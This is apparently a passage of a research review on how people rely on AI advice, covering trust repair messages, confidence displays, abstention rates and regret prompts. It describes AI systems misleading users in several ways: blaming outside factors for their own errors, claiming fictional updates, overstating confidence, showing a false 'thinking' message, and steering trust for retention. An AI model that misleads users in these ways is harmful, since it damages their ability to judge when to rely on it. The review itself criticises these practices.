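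A chatbot designed for a particular problem can do some good. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had a single session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. After a month, their distress scores had fallen by an average of 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 in the control group. The benefit was small, and only 173 people answered the one-month questionnaire. The result is also weak evidence about general chatbots, which people can ask whether to break up.

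### Asking for an opinion or handing over the decision

People are more willing to ask an AI about personal matters than to let it write or act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For each one, they chose which of three AI advisers they would want to ask.

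| What the adviser offered | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| The decision that fitted the participant's values, for reasons that fitted them | 31% |
| The same decision, for reasons based on a competing value | 29% |
| The opposite decision, for reasons that fitted the participant's values | 40% |

The most popular adviser argued against the option that the participant's values seemed to favour. This appears to conflict with the preference for sycophantic AI in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, but those participants chose their own topics, and people may welcome a challenge more easily when the problem isn't theirs. In the adviser study, the researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do, so some may have agreed with the "opposite" decision all along.

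Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message they could edit, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The drafting tasks involved different situations from the advice and action tasks, so the 27% is not strictly comparable.

People with stronger values refused drafts more often. The third of participants whose values differed most in strength refused a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third whose values differed least. This fits the complaints of the Claude users who felt that a message was not really theirs, since a draft can misrepresent more about someone with firm values. But the researchers did not ask about regret, and the drafts were replies to imaginary friends who wanted advice. Some participants may have refused because they thought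 a friend deserved a personal answer.

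## Which designs keep reliance in line with accuracy after a mistake?

Designs that help users tell right advice from wrong can reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, while designs that only raise or lower trust tend to reduce one and increase the other. The most promising experiments gave users different information depending on how much they currently trusted the AI, but they were small.

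Suppose the traveller and her chatbot disagree 100 times about whether to buy or wait. She follows it half the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong. The table shows how many mistakes she makes under each of three possible design changes.

| Effect of the design | Mistakes if the chatbot is right 60 times | Mistakes if the chatbot is right 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 50 |
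| She trusts it more and follows 70% of all its advice | 46 | 54 |
| She trusts it less and follows 30% of all its advice | 54 | 46 |
| She judges it better and follows 70% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice | 30 | 30 |

Winning back a user's trust helps only if the chatbot is usually right when the two disagree, and even then the gain is small. Trust ratings alone therefore can't show whether a design works.

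### Apologies, promises and updates

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) compared messages that an AI might display after a run of errors. A simulated AI named shapes or animals in 30 pictures, and 300 people judged whether each name was correct. The participants knew some of the shapes and animals, such as a rectangle or a cow, but not others, such as an invented shape or a markhor. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants received no feedback, so they could spot errors only in pictures of things they knew.

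Before the last ten pictures, some participants read an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better or a notice that the AI had an updated model. Others read nothing. Trust had fallen during the bad phase, from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. By the end, people who had read about the update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had read nothing, and more than they had trusted it before the errors. The apology came second but clearly outperformed only the denial, which did worst. The promise made little difference.

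Participants explained that a technical upgrade could plausibly fix the problem, but a machine's promise seemed insincere. Some said the same of the apology. People found the denial deceptive because they had seen the AI mislabel things they recognised.

A real update is a good reason to discount old errors, but this one was fictional, and participants could not check it. The AI was equally accurate for everyone in the last phase, so the differences in trust between the groups came from the messages.

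The comparison between messages also relied on trust ratings. With unfamiliar pictures, participants were right about whether to accept the AI's answer only 50% of the time for shapes and 49% for animals. The AI was right 60% of the time overall, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer. They used its performance on familiar pictures as a guide, and the odds that they would accept its answer on the next unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high after it had named a familiar one correctly. This habit works if an AI is about equally reliable on easy and hard questions, but it misleads people if the AI is good only at the easy ones.

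*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should respond to failures, suggests that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as errors accumulate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people lost more trust in a robot that promised to improve and then failed again than in one that did not respond at all. An AI that is right 70% of the time has an 83% chance of making at least one error in its next five recommendations, so a promise to do better will usually fail unless someone has improved the AI.

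For chatbots, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies. People broadly preferred the explanatory ones, but they disagreed about which type suited a hallucination, a false answer the chatbot made up. The study measured preferences after a single mistake and did not include a group that received no apology. An explanation could still help keep reliance in line with accuracy if it tells users where to expect the next error, such as in fares for holiday weeks.

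### More control or more caution

Letting users adjust an algorithm's answers makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. In one study, just under half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly, whether the limit was 2 percentiles or 10.

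People therefore seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. Regret may play a part, since a forecast that users have adjusted is partly their own and may be easier to justify. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Using the model more was an improvement because it forecast better than the participants did. Letting people adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles would presumably also attract them to a bad model, and they could not correct a forecast that was off by 30. Users also can't make a small adjustment to advice on whether to buy or wait.

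Asking people to write their own reasons for the advice, as Tzini and Jain did, also increases uptake without showing whether the advice is right. General warnings instead encourage people to doubt the AI without helping them decide which advice to doubt, and they did not improve performance in Peters and Scharlau's experiments.

### Responding to the user's current trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct users' trust in an AI when it was too high or too low. Members of the public answered two-option science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. In each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence, answered again and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

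These ratings predicted mistakes on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then changed what users saw at these moments. If trust was 4 or lower, users saw the AI's answer with three or four sentences supporting it and had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If trust was 9 or 10, they saw the answer with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Compared with groups that saw only the recommendation and confidence, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31%, depending on the task, and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23%. In both cases, the sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates also fell.

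A final test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of the simulated AI. Thirty people saw its ordinary answers, and another 30 saw answers adapted to how much they trusted it.

| When trust was below 5 or above 8 | Ordinary answers | Adapted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (trust below 5) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted (trust above 8) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

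Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Always showing the doctors reasons for the AI's answer made them less accurate, and always showing people reasons against it made them less accurate when their trust was high and the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones, because the AI also gives reasons for its wrong answers.

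Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. When trust was above 8, making users wait ten seconds after seeing the advice, with no extra information, reduced over-reliance. At low trust, showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice did not help. The message was also misleading, because the AI did no extra thinking.

The main weakness is that low trust can be justified. If the traveller's chatbot is wrong in most of their disagreements and her trust has fallen to 3, persuasive reasons would cause her to make more mistakes. The AI in the main experiments was right 64% or 71% of the time, so users with low trust often trusted it too little. A safer system would compare the user's trust with the AI's record on similar questions and intervene only when the two differ.

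The method also requires users to keep reporting their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's record and users' own answers, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with users' ratings. Users learned the right answer after every problem, which rarely happens with a chatbot. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and those who often distrusted the AI counted for more in the low-trust results.

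### Showing how confident the AI is

Users can use a confidence score to judge which advice to doubt. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 people predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people. Information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar people both helped them tell when to follow the AI, and accuracy for similar people helped slightly more.

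But users could not spot every error from the confidence scores, because the researchers chose cases so that half of the AI's mistakes had high scores. Even a well-calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. In eight puzzles the label matched the answer's accuracy, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. In seven it was reversed, and in five it was medium.

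Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's labels were accurate and by 2 points when they were reversed. With reversed labels, people more often gave up a right answer for a wrong one that the AI had labelled "high", and more often rejected right answers it had labelled "low". The puzzles differed between the conditions and came in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

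In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, an AI that exaggerated its confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, possibly because people give advice too little weight. But an AI that displays 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time is wrong four times as often as that figure implies. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a run of confident errors reduces trust for a long time, so exaggeration may help at first and do harm later.

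An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. Participants were right about 64% of the time without help, while the AI's average confidence was 80%. Their confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Before working with the AI, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, but this link disappeared afterwards.

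This matters because people use their own confidence to decide when to overrule an AI, as the chess players did. Someone whose confidence has risen without any gain in skill may therefore reject good advice. In the groups where the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy rejected correct advice more often, but they also accepted wrong advice less often. The effect on confidence was weaker when participants learned immediately whether they were right.

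Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct users' self-confidence directly. Asking participants to consider why they might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but they found the exercise demanding. Feedback on how well their confidence matched their results also helped. In another study, where participants worked with an AI, correcting their self-confidence reduced under-reliance and improved their decisions, but did not reduce over-reliance.

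### Should an AI say "I don't know"?

When a chatbot replies that it has no answer, the user has no wrong advice to follow. Not guessing also makes the rest of its advice more reliable, so users should see fewer errors, and each one is stronger evidence about the AI.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. The firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models' factual knowledge with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The table gives the rates that Artificial Analysis published for newer or competing models in October and November.

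| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, one guesses at Astra's rate, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, and about 71% of the answers it gives are right. The other guesses at Argon's rate, so it gives about two wrong answers and declines 38, and about 97% of its answers are right. A user can safely follow nearly everything the second chatbot tells her, but has to work out which quarter or so of the first one's answers to reject.

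An AI that declines to answer can leave the user worse off, because a guess can be better than nothing. If a chatbot has a 55% chance of being right about a fare and the traveller would do no better than a coin toss, she makes five fewer good decisions in 100 when it declines. If she would be right 65% of the time alone, declining could prevent up to ten mistakes in 100. The AI should decline only when it is less likely to be right than the user, much as McLaughlin and Spiess argue for withholding recommendations.

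A chatbot could instead give its guess and say that it is unsure. But in the logic puzzles, people rejected right answers labeled low-confidence more often than they accepted them, so an unsure guess may be little more useful to users than no answer. The test figures also concern known facts, so they don't show how often a chatbot guesses when asked about next week's fares or whether to leave a job, where the honest answer is usually a probability.

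### Asking people to think about regret

Designers could ask users to consider regret before they decide. Reb (2008), in *Regret Aversion and Decision Process Quality*, tested such prompts in five experiments, none of which involved an adviser. In the first four, he warned some participants that they would or could find out whether another option would have paid more. In the fifth, he asked some participants how much they would regret choosing the worse of two investment funds, and gave some of them a similar warning. The table compares the averages without and with a prompt.

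| Decision | Participants | Seconds taken | Pieces of information viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four gambles | 49 | 133 → 167 | 68 → 82 (could be chance) |
| Three unknown options | 18 | 42 → 52 | 68 → 91 |
| The same, for real money | 44 | 46 → 56 | 67 → 104 |
| Three unknown options, nothing to look up | 64 | 7 → 12 | |
| Two investment funds | 59 | 109 → 157 | 26 → 34 |

In the investment task, 72% of the prompted participants looked at every piece of information at least once, compared with 39% of the others. The prompted participants spent the extra effort on the funds' objectives and past results, not on the charges, which hardly differed. The evidence is strongest for the gambles and the funds because each person made one decision. In the other three experiments, Reb's tests treated repeated choices by the same person as independent.

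Slower decisions are not necessarily better, and the prompt also changed what people chose. Among the four gambles, 72.7% of unprompted participants picked one of the two riskier options, compared with 40% of those who expected to see what they had missed. The prompt therefore steered people away from the riskier gambles, which paid more on average. In the fourth experiment, prompted participants also refused to see the results of the options they had rejected in 25.9% of choices, compared with 4.1% for unprompted participants. A prompt meant to make users careful could therefore stop them from learning whether the advice they ignored was right.

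Asking people to rate their regret could make them more or less likely to take advice. It made the football bettors far more likely to obey the other student, but it might have the opposite effect on people who already have an answer, like Tzini and Jain's participants.

A prompt that treats both kinds of mistake alike can still push users toward or away from the AI's advice, as the rule for two options shows. Suppose a user expects regret of 0.5 if she follows the AI and is wrong, and none if she ignores it and is wrong. She then follows advice only if its chance of being right is above 0.6. If the prompt doubles her regret over each mistake, her threshold rises to 0.67. If it adds 1 to each, her threshold falls to 0.56. Nobody has measured whether prompts multiply regret or add a fixed amount to it.

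It may be safer to ask users what they would later wish they had checked. Reb and Connolly found that people thinking about careless decisions looked at more feedback than people thinking about painful results. If asked this question, the traveller might check whether her dates fall during a holiday, which would help her whether the chatbot is right or wrong. No experiment has yet tested this with AI advice.

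### Regret that users should keep

Some regret over AI advice is undeserved, because good advice can turn out badly, and it is fair for designers to relieve that regret. Showing the traveller how the same advice worked out on similar trips would be honest and might stop her from rejecting good advice next time.

If the advice was bad, however, a design that removes her regret also removes her reason to be careful. Suppose the chatbot overlooked a public holiday and then told her that fares had risen unexpectedly everywhere. She would probably feel disappointed with the market instead of regretting that she had listened, and would follow the chatbot's advice again before the next holiday.

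Companies may have an incentive to restore trust even when it isn't deserved. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot made navigation errors, and blaming outside factors restored more trust than any other explanation. A company that chose its messages by how much trust they restored would end up blaming outside factors, whether or not they were responsible. Hiding the outcomes of advice that users ignored would also spare them regret, but it would deprive them of feedback they need.

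Systems that adapt to users' trust carry a similar risk, because a company that knows when a user is losing trust could use this to keep her as a customer. Srinivasan and Thomason want designers to tell users when an assistant is estimating their trust. Users would also need to know why the assistant is suddenly giving them reasons to agree with it.
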